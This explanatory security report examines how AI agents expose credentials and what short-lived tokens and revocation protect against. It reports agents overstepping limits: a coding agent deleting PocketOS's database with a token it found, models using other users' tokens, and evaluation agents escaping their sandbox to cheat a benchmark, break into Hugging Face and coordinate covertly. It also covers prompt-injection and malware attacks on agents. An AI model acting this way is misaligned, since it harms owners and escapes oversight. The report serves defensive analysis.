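In August 2025, attackers who had compromised Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects, used AI tools on developers' own machines to look for credentials. According to Plushcap's *S1ngularity*, which summarizes the Nx team's review of the incident, the attackers exploited an injection flaw in a GitHub workflow to steal the token the team used to publish its packages. They then released malicious versions under the Nx name. These versions stayed available for about four hours according to Plushcap, and for just over five according to Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*.

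A JavaScript package can include a script that runs automatically on installation. The malicious script described in Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* ran with the access of whoever installed the package and searched for cryptocurrency wallets, GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and secrets in environment variables. It also checked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q so that it could use them in the search. The script uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories, where anyone could read the credentials. Okta puts the number of stolen developer credentials in the thousands.

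Kurmi calls it the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools in this way. It is hard to tell how much the tools added, because the script was also collecting credentials directly and could open every file that an agent could open under the developer's account. An agent would have been useful mainly because it can search machines that are set up differently without a separate rule for each setup. Okta compares this use of the tools to "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on a machine instead of bringing their own.

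Afterward the Nx team removed the packages, revoked the publishing token and set up the package registry to accept releases from an approved workflow instead of a stored token. This closed the route the attackers had used. Developers who had installed the packages still had to replace their own credentials.

More recent research suggests that an agent can set off hostile code just by starting up. Many coding agents begin a session by running Git commands to find out which project they are in and what has changed. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports that Manifold Security demonstrated an attack on this step, called GitSpawn, that lets an attacker run code with all the access of the person who started the agent.

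### AWS credentials in AgentCore

Companies can also run agents on a cloud provider's machines, away from any developer's files. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs each agent or tool in its own small virtual machine. The customer attaches an execution role, which is the set of AWS permissions the agent needs. Each virtual machine has its own metadata service, which supplies the role's credentials.

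In September 2026 BeyondTrust, which sells software for managing privileged access, reported in *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* that an attacker with a single AWS permission could read the credentials of any AgentCore execution role, by a route that bypasses "the agent, the model, and its guardrails". The same design underlies AgentCore's agents, code interpreter and browser.

The attacker needs an identity in the customer's AWS account that has the permission. They might be an employee, or an intruder with a stolen credential that grants little access. For example, a tester might have permission to work with an agent but not to read customer records. If the agent's role can read those records, the tester can take the role's credentials and read them without prompting the agent. BeyondTrust showed this was possible and recommended ways for customers to detect it, but did not report a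 theft.

AWS had advertised its code interpreter's sandbox mode as "complete isolation". In March, BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) showed that code inside the sandbox could still look up internet addresses and use the lookups to exchange data or commands with an outsider. AWS responded with further changes, and by late April BeyondTrust reported that data could no longer leave this way.

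The interpreter also mishandled the names of software packages. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), a bulletin from June, its package installation function checked names against an incomplete list of forbidden patterns, so a specially written name could get past the check. Five weeks later, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) described another flaw in the same function that might let an authenticated user run arbitrary commands in the sandbox. The bulletin lists versions before 1.18.1 as affected. Whoever writes a list of forbidden inputs has to think of everything an attacker might try, which is the same weakness Guan saw in Anthropic's blocked command.

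### The Binance theft

An AI tool also played a part in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Binance's investigation shows that the tool gave the attackers access to machines, but not that it gave them the credential they used in the theft.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that attackers infected an engineer's computer through a sham job interview. On October 20 they used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it compromised two colleagues' machines. One of these machines held a token for deploying containers. Nine days later, the attackers worked from the other machine and used the stolen credentials to deploy a container and start a malicious script. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the script targeted the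 service that signs transactions for Binance's wallets.

Neither journalist explains how the tool gave the attackers control. It may have held credentials for the colleagues' machines or already been able to run commands on them. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the company now thinks the tool had too much access. The day after the theft, Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. If that is right, the attackers got the service to sign their transactions without copying a key, as an agent can do through a signing socket.

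### Would a model that resists injection solve the problem?

One response to these cases is to make the model better at ignoring strangers' instructions. The argument for relying on this has three premises: outsiders get credentials from agents by persuading the model, developers can make models so hard to persuade that such attacks rarely succeed, and agents become useful enough by reading widely to justify a rare successful attack.

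The argument has some support. RyotaK had to refine the hostile issue before Claude followed its instructions, and the attack on Gemini took a series of escalating comments, so the models already resisted cruder attempts. A better model also protects every project that adopts it, whereas maintainers would have to individually repair the workflows that Wang and colleagues found vulnerable. Google took this approach when it responded to Comment and Control by changing the model's instructions and leaving the agent's tools as they were.

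Other vendor statements, by contrast, acknowledged the risk. Anthropic said that its reviewing tool was not built to withstand prompt injection. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports that one vendor had predicted the leak in its system card, a document describing a model's behavior and testing.

Even rare successes are hard to accept when credentials are at stake, because an attacker can try many times and may need only one success if it yields a bearer token. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a model resists 99.9% of attempts (an invented figure), an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and about a 63% chance in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent. Vigilant maintainers might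 block the attacker after a few, but the attacker can also practice on the same agent in a private repository and submit only the version that works.

Outsiders who use hostile code don't have to persuade the model. Suppose the developer in the earlier example asks the agent to fix a failing test, and the agent first installs the project's dependencies, as the developer would expect. If one of them is a compromised release like those of Nx, its installation script can read the GitHub login file and the publishing key and request the cloud role's credentials. The model has followed only the developer's instructions, so even perfect resistance to injection would not have prevented the leak. The AgentCore route does not involve the model at all.

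The same package would have stolen secrets from a developer who had no agent, so hostile code is not a problem peculiar to AI. Even so, a resistant model doesn't make broad read access safe. A careful model could refuse when malware asks it to search for secrets, but refusing would have removed only one of the Nx script's ways of searching. The model could also inspect packages before installing them, which might catch some malicious releases. But the Nx releases were new versions of a popular package under its usual name, and a model that missed one would have exposed everything on the machine.

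Keeping unneeded credentials out of the environment protects against both hostile text and hostile code, and a credential broker can do the same for a secret the task needs. Resistance to injection still matters for access the agent has to keep, such as permission to push a branch, because it is the only protection until someone reviews the change.

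## Agents that use credentials nobody gave them

An agent can misuse a credential without interference from an outsider. While working on a legitimate task for its user, it may hit an obstacle and get past it with a password or token it found along the way. Resistance to prompt injection doesn't prevent this, because the agent is trying to do what its user asked.

### Ability and authorization

An agent is able to use a credential if it can present the credential, directly or through another program, to a service that accepts it. The agent is authorized to use the credential if someone entitled to permit that use has done so. A service can check only whether the credential is valid and what it allows. For example, a code host can't determine from a valid token why the token was on the machine, or whether the developer who saved it there would approve of the request.

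Programmers often use "authorization" to mean the service's own check on a request. In that narrower sense, a hosting provider can authorize the deletion of a database that nobody at the customer's company wanted to delete.

Permission covers particular uses of a credential. A developer who asks an agent to fix a failing test and open a pull request has implicitly permitted it to push a branch with the saved GitHub login. The same login can delete a colleague's branches, which the developer has not permitted. Suppose the test fails because it needs a data file from the company's storage. The agent can get the cloud role's credentials from the metadata service, and the storage service will accept them. Whether the agent may download the file depends on things it probably can't look up, such as the company's rules about copying that data and what the role is for, and a new employee who didn't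 know these things would probably ask.

Agents use credentials nobody gave them for ordinary reasons. A missing login produces an error message, much as a bug does, and the agent's job is to get past errors. A name like `NPM_TOKEN` identifies the service that accepts the token but not who may use it or for what. Users rarely specify this in their instructions, because they may have forgotten that the token exists.

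### A missing configuration file

In the mildest case, an agent read far more than it needed. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reported in November that a coding assistant doing a routine code review could not find its configuration file and read all of the computer's environment variables instead. It leaked live credentials, including production passwords and tokens for human resources systems, and the problem recurred across ten sessions.

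It was reasonable for the assistant to look in the environment for a setting, but it should not have read everything there. To print one variable, it would have had to know the variable's name, whereas a single short command prints them all. The printed values normally reach the model, as does the debugging output of carelessly written skills. The assistant's permission to find a setting did not cover the human resources tokens, although Udinmwen does not describe it using any of them to log in.

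Repeated reads matter more than any single one. Udinmwen attributes them to agents lacking institutional memory and ignoring past warnings. A person who had printed the production passwords once would probably be more careful the next day, but an agent usually starts a new session without the previous conversation. A correction therefore has to go into a file that the agent reads every session. Removing the passwords from its environment is better.

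The evidence for this case is thin. TechRadar, which published the story, says in one summary that the assistant read the environment variables and in another that it read entire configuration files. The headline also relies on the assistant's own admission. An admission can be right about which commands ran, since the commands and their output are in the conversation, but it is poor evidence of why the model chose them.

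### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups with one request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

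Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent deleted the data on April 24, 2026, during a routine task in a staging environment, which is a separate area for testing code. After finding a credential mismatch, the agent searched files unrelated to the task, found a Railway token with the highest level of access, and used it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* adds that the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway storage volume, which held the production data and the recent backups.

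Nobody had given the agent the token for this task or asked it to delete a volume. The Verge reports that PocketOS had not realized the token allowed this kind of access, so even a careful employee deciding whether to leave it in that file would have underestimated the danger.

Crane blamed both vendors as well as the agent. According to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, he said Railway's interface had not asked for confirmation or restricted the token to one environment. PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old backup, and its customers lost access to reservations and new signups over a weekend. Railway was then able to restore the missing data, but only because it kept disaster backups elsewhere that the token could not reach. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* credits Railway's chief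 executive, Jake Cooper, with helping to restore the data within an hour of responding to Crane's post.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote what he called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. The Verge recommends caution because part of the story comes from the chatbot. The main facts don't depend on the confession, since the data disappeared and Railway had to restore it. If the list is accurate, the agent had instructions against this kind of action and took it anyway, so adding another written rule would be a weak remedy.

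Anthropic had already seen the same model use other people's credentials. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case from internal use in which the model lacked the GitHub login it needed for a task, found another user's token and used it without asking. In another case, the model sent a message with a Slack token it found on the machine, although nobody had given it a way to use Slack. Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that earlier versions of that model searched process information for credentials and sometimes obtained ones that the company had deliberately withheld. Anthropic selected these anecdotes, so they don't establish how often the behavior occurs, but they make PocketOS's experience look less like an isolated case.

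### The credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the benchmark's solutions, which they inferred the company might host.

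In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible, that the intruder had obtained several credentials used by its services. It published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Delinea, which sells access-management software, quotes that account at length in *Every credential was a read* (2026) and concentrates on the credentials.

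The agents started with credentials that anyone could have found, though accidentally publishing a credential doesn't give anyone permission to use it. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on July 10. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, then posted the credentials on a message board that the agents had improvised among themselves. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, counted 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of the site's public datasets. The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services, which OpenAI (2026) identified in a July statement.

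A program that processed datasets for Hugging Face needed to connect to an internal database, so its environment contained the password. The agents read the password and, according to Delinea, logged in to the database six minutes after gaining full control of a production machine. Hugging Face found no changes to the data and no sign of bulk copying. The program needed the password, but anything else that could read its environment could use the password too, and because the password was static, it would work until someone changed it.

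About half an hour later, the agents began reading the cluster's secret objects, which hold credentials that software in a Kubernetes cluster can request. One object held 136 keys. Hugging Face wrote of this read, "Everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from it." Anyone permitted to open the object received every key in it, so each key was only as well protected as the weakest route to the object.

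One of the 136 was a reusable key for adding machines to Hugging Face's private network, which runs on Tailscale's software. The agents used it to enroll 181 devices. Tailscale stresses that they exploited no vulnerability in its product. The key worked as designed, but Hugging Face had not approved the agents to use it.

Hugging Face used an internal connector with one credential to reach all its clusters, and had mistakenly put that credential in the group with full administrative control. The agents used the credential at 22:43 UTC on July 11, less than three hours after they logged in to the database. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* calls this the most instructive detail of the day and says the problem was organizational, not technical.

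The two companies describe the resulting access differently. Hugging Face reports administrator access to two clusters within one second, and traces of the same access on most of the others with that configuration. OpenAI reports administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and the creation of a highly privileged container in another. Either way, sharing the credential removed the boundary between clusters and made the records less useful, because the credential couldn't be used to tell which cluster a request came from.

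The stolen secrets also included a private key with which Hugging Face signed identity tokens. Someone who steals a token can act as one user until the token expires or its owner revokes it, but someone with the signing key can make new tokens, which services will accept because the signatures are genuine. Revoking the forged tokens one by one would not help, so Hugging Face had to replace the key. That also invalidates legitimate tokens signed with the old key and requires every service that checks the signatures to switch to the new one.

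Hugging Face reported in July that the agents had used forged tokens only to read their own private datasets, but OpenAI later reported that an agent had forged a token from the stolen signing material and downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a related benchmark, which is consistent with Hugging Face's statement that the agents reached no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with the tests.

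Narrow permissions did stop one agent, at least on the route it tried, whereas the connector's broad permissions had let another through. The agent obtained temporary credentials for a production machine and used them to look up that machine and the container on it. When it tried to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets, the cluster denied those requests.

The agents also misused a credential they had been given. In May, OpenAI had given agents in training runs a shared credential for an internal service from which they installed software packages. The agents used it to leave files with messages for one another, creating their first message board. According to OpenAI, this required no vulnerability. The service allowed agents to write files, and nobody had decided whether they could use those files to exchange messages.

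Hugging Face revoked and replaced the stolen credentials, and advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The replacements also helped identify the intruder. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

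According to Delinea, Anthropic then looked for similar events and disclosed that three Claude models had entered three organizations' production systems during misconfigured security evaluations, using techniques as basic as exploiting weak passwords. An agent that guesses a password is also using a credential nobody gave it, but removing stray credentials from its machine would not prevent this, because the weakness is in the service that accepts the password.

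### Whether these cases call for a new threat model

A threat model describes who might harm a system, what they could do and what they want. Security teams use it to decide which protections are worth adding. Most threat models include outside attackers, employees who steal and employees who make mistakes. An agent looking for a way to finish its task doesn't fit any of these categories well. It may search for credentials as actively as a thief, but it does so on behalf of a user who doesn't know it is searching.

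One argument for a new model is that agents are persistent. A person without the right login usually asks for help after a few failed attempts. OpenAI says it trained the research model behind most of the intrusion to be highly persistent, and its report calls persistence a valuable trait that can amplify misalignment. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Delinea reduces the escalation to twelve steps, each exploiting a familiar weakness, and argues that the difficult part was finding the sequence that connected them. A persistent agent can try many tedious combinations that a human attacker might not bother with. (Delinea's own labels mark only four of the twelve steps as "reads", although it counts ten. The other steps include logging in with a stolen credential and running code.)

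Access can also outlast the agent that gained it. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated through their message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents were involved, all of which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. A credential that one agent found was therefore available to agents in later evaluations. On July 19, agents running on a different model recovered signing-key material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package service and used it to make themselves administrators again.

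The argument from speed is strong for PocketOS, where no one could have intervened in the nine seconds between the request and the loss. It is weaker for Hugging Face because, although individual steps took seconds, the recorded campaign lasted more than four days, including about two and a half inside the company's infrastructure. According to Delinea, Hugging Face's monitoring connected the signs of an attack but failed to escalate the alert. A faster response could have interrupted the intrusion, so part of the failure was an ordinary problem with weekend staffing and alarms.

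Employees who find a colleague's password may leave it alone because they fear dismissal or prosecution. An agent has no job or liberty to lose, but a prosecution might make companies more careful. Schneier asks why the US authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and compares the intrusion to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped its author's control. One of his readers replied that intent would be harder to prove here, because the conduct looks more like recklessness.

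*The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer that draws on METR's data, counts at least 20 transcripts in which an agent considered whether it should take part and three in which an agent considered warning a human. METR found no evidence that any agent tried to warn one. So an owner can't assume that an agent will stop once it recognizes the problem.

Others see these as ordinary failures to restrict access. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a major operational failure in security, not a demonstration of AI capability. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* is milder: "The techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not." It recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine accounts, which security teams already apply to other software. Delinea writes of Hugging Face's decisive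 configuration errors that "a human would have walked through them too".

This view holds up well in each case, and none of the remedies requires knowing whether the intruder is an AI. A token that could not delete production volumes would have protected PocketOS from the agent, a careless contractor or a thief. The coding assistant could not have printed production passwords if there had been none in its environment. At Hugging Face, separate credentials for each cluster, none with full administrative control, would have limited the damage from the theft of any one of them.

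But a threat model also determines which known weaknesses a company fixes first, and agents change that order. Companies have tolerated stray credentials partly because few people would look for them and fewer would use them. Tailscale makes this argument about its customer's 136 keys, saying that protecting a large store of credentials used to be a low priority but that with rogue agents "the big credential vault is the prize". Tailscale sells a product that would have kept those keys out of reach, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the reasoning is sound, because rare events add up, as they do with repeated injection attempts. If an agent uses a stray token in one session out of 10,000 (an invented figure), a company that runs 500 sessions a day should expect this about once every 20 days.

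How far this incident generalizes depends on the safeguards in place. For the July evaluation, OpenAI reduced the models' refusals of hacking requests and left out the classifiers that block dangerous activity in its public products. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) emphasizes that models are more capable of complex attacks when someone has removed such safeguards. OpenAI says that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. That is plausible, but OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and detecting an intrusion doesn't necessarily prevent it. The incident therefore shows what capable agents can do with badly protected credentials, but it is weak evidence of what a commercial coding agent will do in ordinary use.

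PocketOS is better evidence on that point because its agent was a commercial product running a publicly available model on a routine task. Udinmwen also describes an assistant doing routine work, and doesn't suggest that anyone had switched off its safeguards. What both agents did was much smaller than the intrusion at Hugging Face, and neither seems to have needed any hacking skill. So a sensible addition to a company's threat model is the modest assumption that an approved agent, working for an honest employee, may search for credentials and try the ones it finds. On the example machine, that possibility makes the publishing key and the cloud role urgent problems even if no package or bug report is malicious.

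## What a short lifetime protects against

An expired credential is harmless, whoever finds it. If the Railway token that the PocketOS agent found had been valid for only an hour, it would probably have expired before the agent opened the file. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends short-lived credentials for agents and describes them as an alternative to explicit revocation. Short lifetimes work well against some leaks and hardly at all against others, depending mainly on whether the person or agent misusing a token can get another one.

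### Expiry, rotation, refresh and revocation

A credential's lifetime runs from its issue to its expiry, the moment after which services should refuse it. The issuer normally sets the expiry in advance, so it takes effect even if nobody notices a leak. Revocation ends a credential early, but somebody has to decide to revoke it.

Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one. Suppose an agent prints a repository token into a log on Monday, and on Tuesday the company issues a new token without revoking the old one. The company has rotated the credential, but the copy in the log still works.

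Refresh means using a longer-lived credential, called a refresh token, to get a new access token without another login. The previous access token normally stays valid until it expires.

### Getting a short-lived token without a stored key

A program could get short-lived tokens by presenting a permanent key, but then the permanent key would have to be on the machine. Many platforms instead accept a signed statement about which software is asking. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes how this works for automated workflows:

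1. An administrator sets the cloud provider to trust identity tokens from GitHub, and specifies which workflows may use which cloud role.
2. When a job runs, GitHub creates and signs an identity token for it. The token names the repository, branch, commit, workflow and run, as well as the audience that should accept it.
3. The job sends the identity token to the cloud provider.
4. The provider validates the token and compares its contents with the administrator's conditions. If they match, it returns a temporary access token for the role.

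GitHub's sample identity token expires five minutes after issue, and the cloud token a job receives in exchange for it lasts only as long as the job. Code hosts and package registries can use the same kind of exchange. The Nx team adopted it for releases after attackers stole its stored publishing token.

The exchange removes a key that could otherwise turn up in a log or settings file years later. But any program that can read what the job uses to request identity tokens can request them too, as in RyotaK's attack on Anthropic's workflow.

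### The exposure window

Suppose a thief copies one token and has no way to get another. The copy works until it expires or the owner revokes it, whichever comes first. If *R* is the token's remaining life when the thief copies it, and *D* is the time from copying until a revocation takes effect, the exposure window is

*W* = min(*R*, *D*)

*D* includes the time the owner takes to notice the theft, which is usually the longest part.

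If the thief is equally likely to copy the token at any moment of its lifetime *T*, the token has *T*/2 left on average when it is stolen. This is also the average exposure window when detection takes longer than *T*. If detection takes a shorter time *D*, revocation ends any exposure that would have lasted longer than *D*, and the average falls to *D* − *D*²/(2*T*).

The table assumes that detection and revocation take two days and that the thief makes one request a second.

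| Credential | Longest window | Average window | Requests in the longest window | Requests on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day key | 48 hours | 47.5 hours | 172,800 | 170,880 |
| One-hour token | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| Ten-minute token | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 600 | 300 |

Replacing the 90-day key with a 30-day one would reduce the average period of misuse only from 47.5 hours to 46.4, because revocation ends most of the misuse in either case. A shorter lifetime makes a large difference only when it is shorter than the time to detection. If nobody ever detects the theft, the average falls from 45 days to 15.

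Large platforms give many tokens a default lifetime of about an hour. Access tokens from Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, last one hour by default. When people log in to AWS through their company's identity system, their role's credentials also last one hour by default, and an administrator can raise this to 12 hours. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives a range of 15 minutes to 36 hours for temporary credentials more generally, with a default of 12 hours. An agent that needs 20 minutes to fix a test doesn't need a credential that lasts 12 hours.

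The two-day delay in the table is realistic. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how malicious code from a compromised release of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, ran on the monitoring software company's build machines on May 11, 2026, and leaked credentials. The company replaced the ones it knew about but missed one. Attackers first used it 60 hours later, then copied all of the company's repositories. The security team learned of a ransom demand about 49 hours after the first misuse and suspended the known affected credentials five days after the leak.

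If the missed credential had been a one-hour token, it would have expired at least 59 hours before anyone misused it, which would have protected Grafana Labs as long as the attackers had no way to get another. The company now has a credential broker that issues short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens, and it required each repository to switch to the broker before normal work could resume.

The average of *T*/2 applies when the thief copies the token at a random moment. Hostile code that runs at the start of a job may find a token with nearly its whole lifetime left, but a token in last month's transcript has almost certainly expired. Short lifetimes are therefore most effective against the forgotten copies that agents leave in logs, caches and settings files. Expiry would have disabled the years-old credentials that GitGuardian found still working, even if their owners never learned of the leak.

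The number of requests is also a poor measure of harm. The PocketOS agent deleted a database with a single request, so a credential that expires after ten minutes still leaves enough time to delete one.

### If the intruder can get new tokens

Now suppose that an intruder, or an agent misusing its access, stays in the execution environment for 48 hours and can obtain new tokens there. It gets a new one-hour token whenever the old one expires. If it gets the last one just before the owner removes the intruder or agent, that token works for another hour, so the misuse can last up to 49 hours. The maximum is the time spent in the environment plus one token lifetime, so ten-minute tokens would reduce it only to 48 hours and 10 minutes.

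At one request a second, a thief could make 176,400 requests with the one-hour tokens, slightly more than the 172,800 possible with the 90-day key if the owner revoked it after 48 hours. Expiry limits use only after the intruder loses access. It helps when the owner removes the intruder but overlooks a copied credential, as Grafana Labs did. An overlooked one-hour token stops working within the hour, while a 90-day key may work for weeks.

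OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, enough time to replace a one-hour token about 60 times. An agent running on the example machine could likewise keep replacing the cloud role's credentials as they expire, so cutting their lifetime from a few hours to one would barely restrict it.

TanStack, whose compromised release led to the leak at Grafana Labs, was already following the usual advice. According to the security company Endor Labs, its release process used identity tokens instead of a stored publishing key, and every team member had two-factor login. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that attackers exploited a badly configured pull request workflow to plant files in a cache that later runs reuse to save time. This got their code into a trusted run, where it took the identity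 token from the runner's memory.

Between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The package registry accepted them because the token came from TanStack's release process. Grafana Labs' machines ran the malicious code at 19:21. An even shorter token lifetime would probably not have helped, since a script can use a token as soon as it gets it. TanStack needed to keep outsiders' code away from any run that could publish.

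A refresh token can produce new access tokens from anywhere, so an intruder can keep using it after leaving the environment where it was stored. If an agent can read both a one-hour access token and the refresh token stored beside it, the exposure calculation should use the refresh token's lifetime, which may be much longer. Revoking the refresh token prevents further renewals, but the last access token may continue to work. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) reports that ordinary Entra ID access tokens can remain usable for up to 90 minutes after revocation.

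A stolen signing key, such as Hugging Face's, is worse than a stolen token because the thief can forge tokens and choose their expiry dates. The issuer's usual token lifetime then offers no protection unless services refuse tokens with unusually long lifetimes. Even if they do, the thief can keep forging new tokens until services stop trusting the key.

### Revoking a token before it expires

Revoking a token works only if the service receiving the token has been informed of it. Many access tokens are self-contained, meaning they carry their permissions and expiry in a signed form that a service can check on its own. ERNW explains that a service that checks tokens this way never contacts the issuer, so it continues to accept revoked tokens.

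Token introspection, specified in Richer's *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (2015), solves this by having the service send the token to the issuer, which replies whether it is active. For an active token, the reply can include its permissions, audience and expiry. A service may cache the reply to reduce delays and traffic, but if it does so for five minutes, a revoked token can work for up to five more minutes. Richer notes that highly sensitive services can turn off caching. According to ERNW, Microsoft does not offer introspection in Entra ID because it considers the overhead of an extra request for every API call too high.

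The OpenID Shared Signals Framework has the issuer notify services instead. It became a final standard in September 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group*. One system sends another signed messages about security events, or the receiver periodically checks for new ones. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (OpenID Foundation, 2025), defines specific messages, including one for a revoked session. If a company disables an agent's account, its identity service can send this message to the code host, which can then refuse the agent's token even though the signature is valid and the token has not expired. The OpenID Foundation intends these messages for "human or robotic users", but both the sender and the receiver have to support them.

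Microsoft's continuous access evaluation uses this approach. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. The table compares ERNW's measurements with data on two other providers. The Google figures come from Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, published by the security company Aikido. AWS documents its cut-off in *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*.

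| What the owner revokes | Delay |
|---|---|
| Microsoft tokens for SharePoint and Teams | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds |
| Microsoft tokens for Exchange | Often up to 5 minutes |
| AWS role sessions | Covers sessions issued up to about 30 seconds after the request |
| Google API key | Median about 16 minutes, longest nearly 23 |
| Newer Gemini API key | About 1 minute |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds |

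ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event, and Leon ran ten trials with the Google API keys, so their figures are rough guides. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one of Leon's trials and 5% in another. Google tells users in its console that a deleted key can no longer make requests, but it closed Leon's report of the delay as "won't fix". In most of his trials, a ten-minute token issued at the moment of deletion would have expired before the deleted key stopped working.

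Coverage is a bigger problem for Microsoft than speed. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft services, and only 33 of those services supported continuous access evaluation. Azure's storage service and secrets vault showed no sign of supporting it. A program also has to ask for a revocable token to get one, so a thief with a stolen refresh token may be able to request an ordinary token instead.

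Support for software identities is narrower still. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's main programming interface for its business data. It also excludes managed identities, which Azure can attach to a machine so that software there needs no stored key. If an administrator disabled a managed identity, this mechanism would therefore not stop an agent from using the token it already had. An administrator who suspects misuse of a supported application can mark it as compromised, which Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes as a quick way to cut off its access.

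With continuous access evaluation, Microsoft allows tokens to last up to 28 hours. If a theft goes unnoticed for two days, a 28-hour token can work for up to 28 hours, while an ordinary one works for about an hour. Fast revocation makes up for the longer lifetime only if the owner or an automatic check reacts within about an hour, so the longer lifetime seems to weaken security, although Microsoft says it does not. ERNW found the longer lifetime at only seven of the 33 services, and administrators can restore the shorter one by setting how often users must sign in.

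When an administrator revokes a role's sessions, AWS adds a rule that denies every request from sessions that began before a cut-off time. Later sessions aren't affected, so an intruder who can still reach the machine's metadata service may be able to get new credentials. The rule also cuts off legitimate users of the role, who may lose unsaved work. An administrator can avoid this by denying only one particular session. AWS checks a role's permissions each time someone uses its credentials, so an administrator can also narrow what an existing session may do, and the change usually takes effect within a few minutes.

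### What short lifetimes cost

Microsoft tried shortening access token lifetimes for everyone but gave up because this made its services less reliable "without eliminating risks". Kasselman and colleagues argue that automatic renewal removes the risk of downtime from expired credentials. It prevents outages caused by someone forgetting to replace a key, but it also makes every task depend on the issuer being available.

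This risk depends on the token's lifetime, *T*. If programs renew their tokens only at expiry and the tokens' ages are evenly spread, an outage of length *L* interrupts a share *L*/*T* of the programs, or all of them if it lasts longer than *T*. A ten-minute outage would interrupt every program with a ten-minute token, one in six with a one-hour token and about one in 13,000 with a 90-day key. Programs can reduce the risk by renewing early. A program that replaces its one-hour token every 30 minutes can keep working through any outage shorter than half an hour.

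Long tasks need their tokens renewed. If the agent's own commands can renew them, the agent can keep its access for as long as it runs, as in the 49-hour example. A host process or credential broker can instead renew the token with a credential that the agent can't read. The owner can then end the agent's access within one token lifetime by refusing the next renewal.

An agent whose token expires in the middle of a task may also do what companies want to prevent and go looking for another, as the PocketOS agent did after a credential mismatch. Renewing the token before it expires avoids the interruption, but revoking it early can still cause one. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation*, documentation for an identity management product, warns that long-running operations fail if access is revoked while they are in progress.

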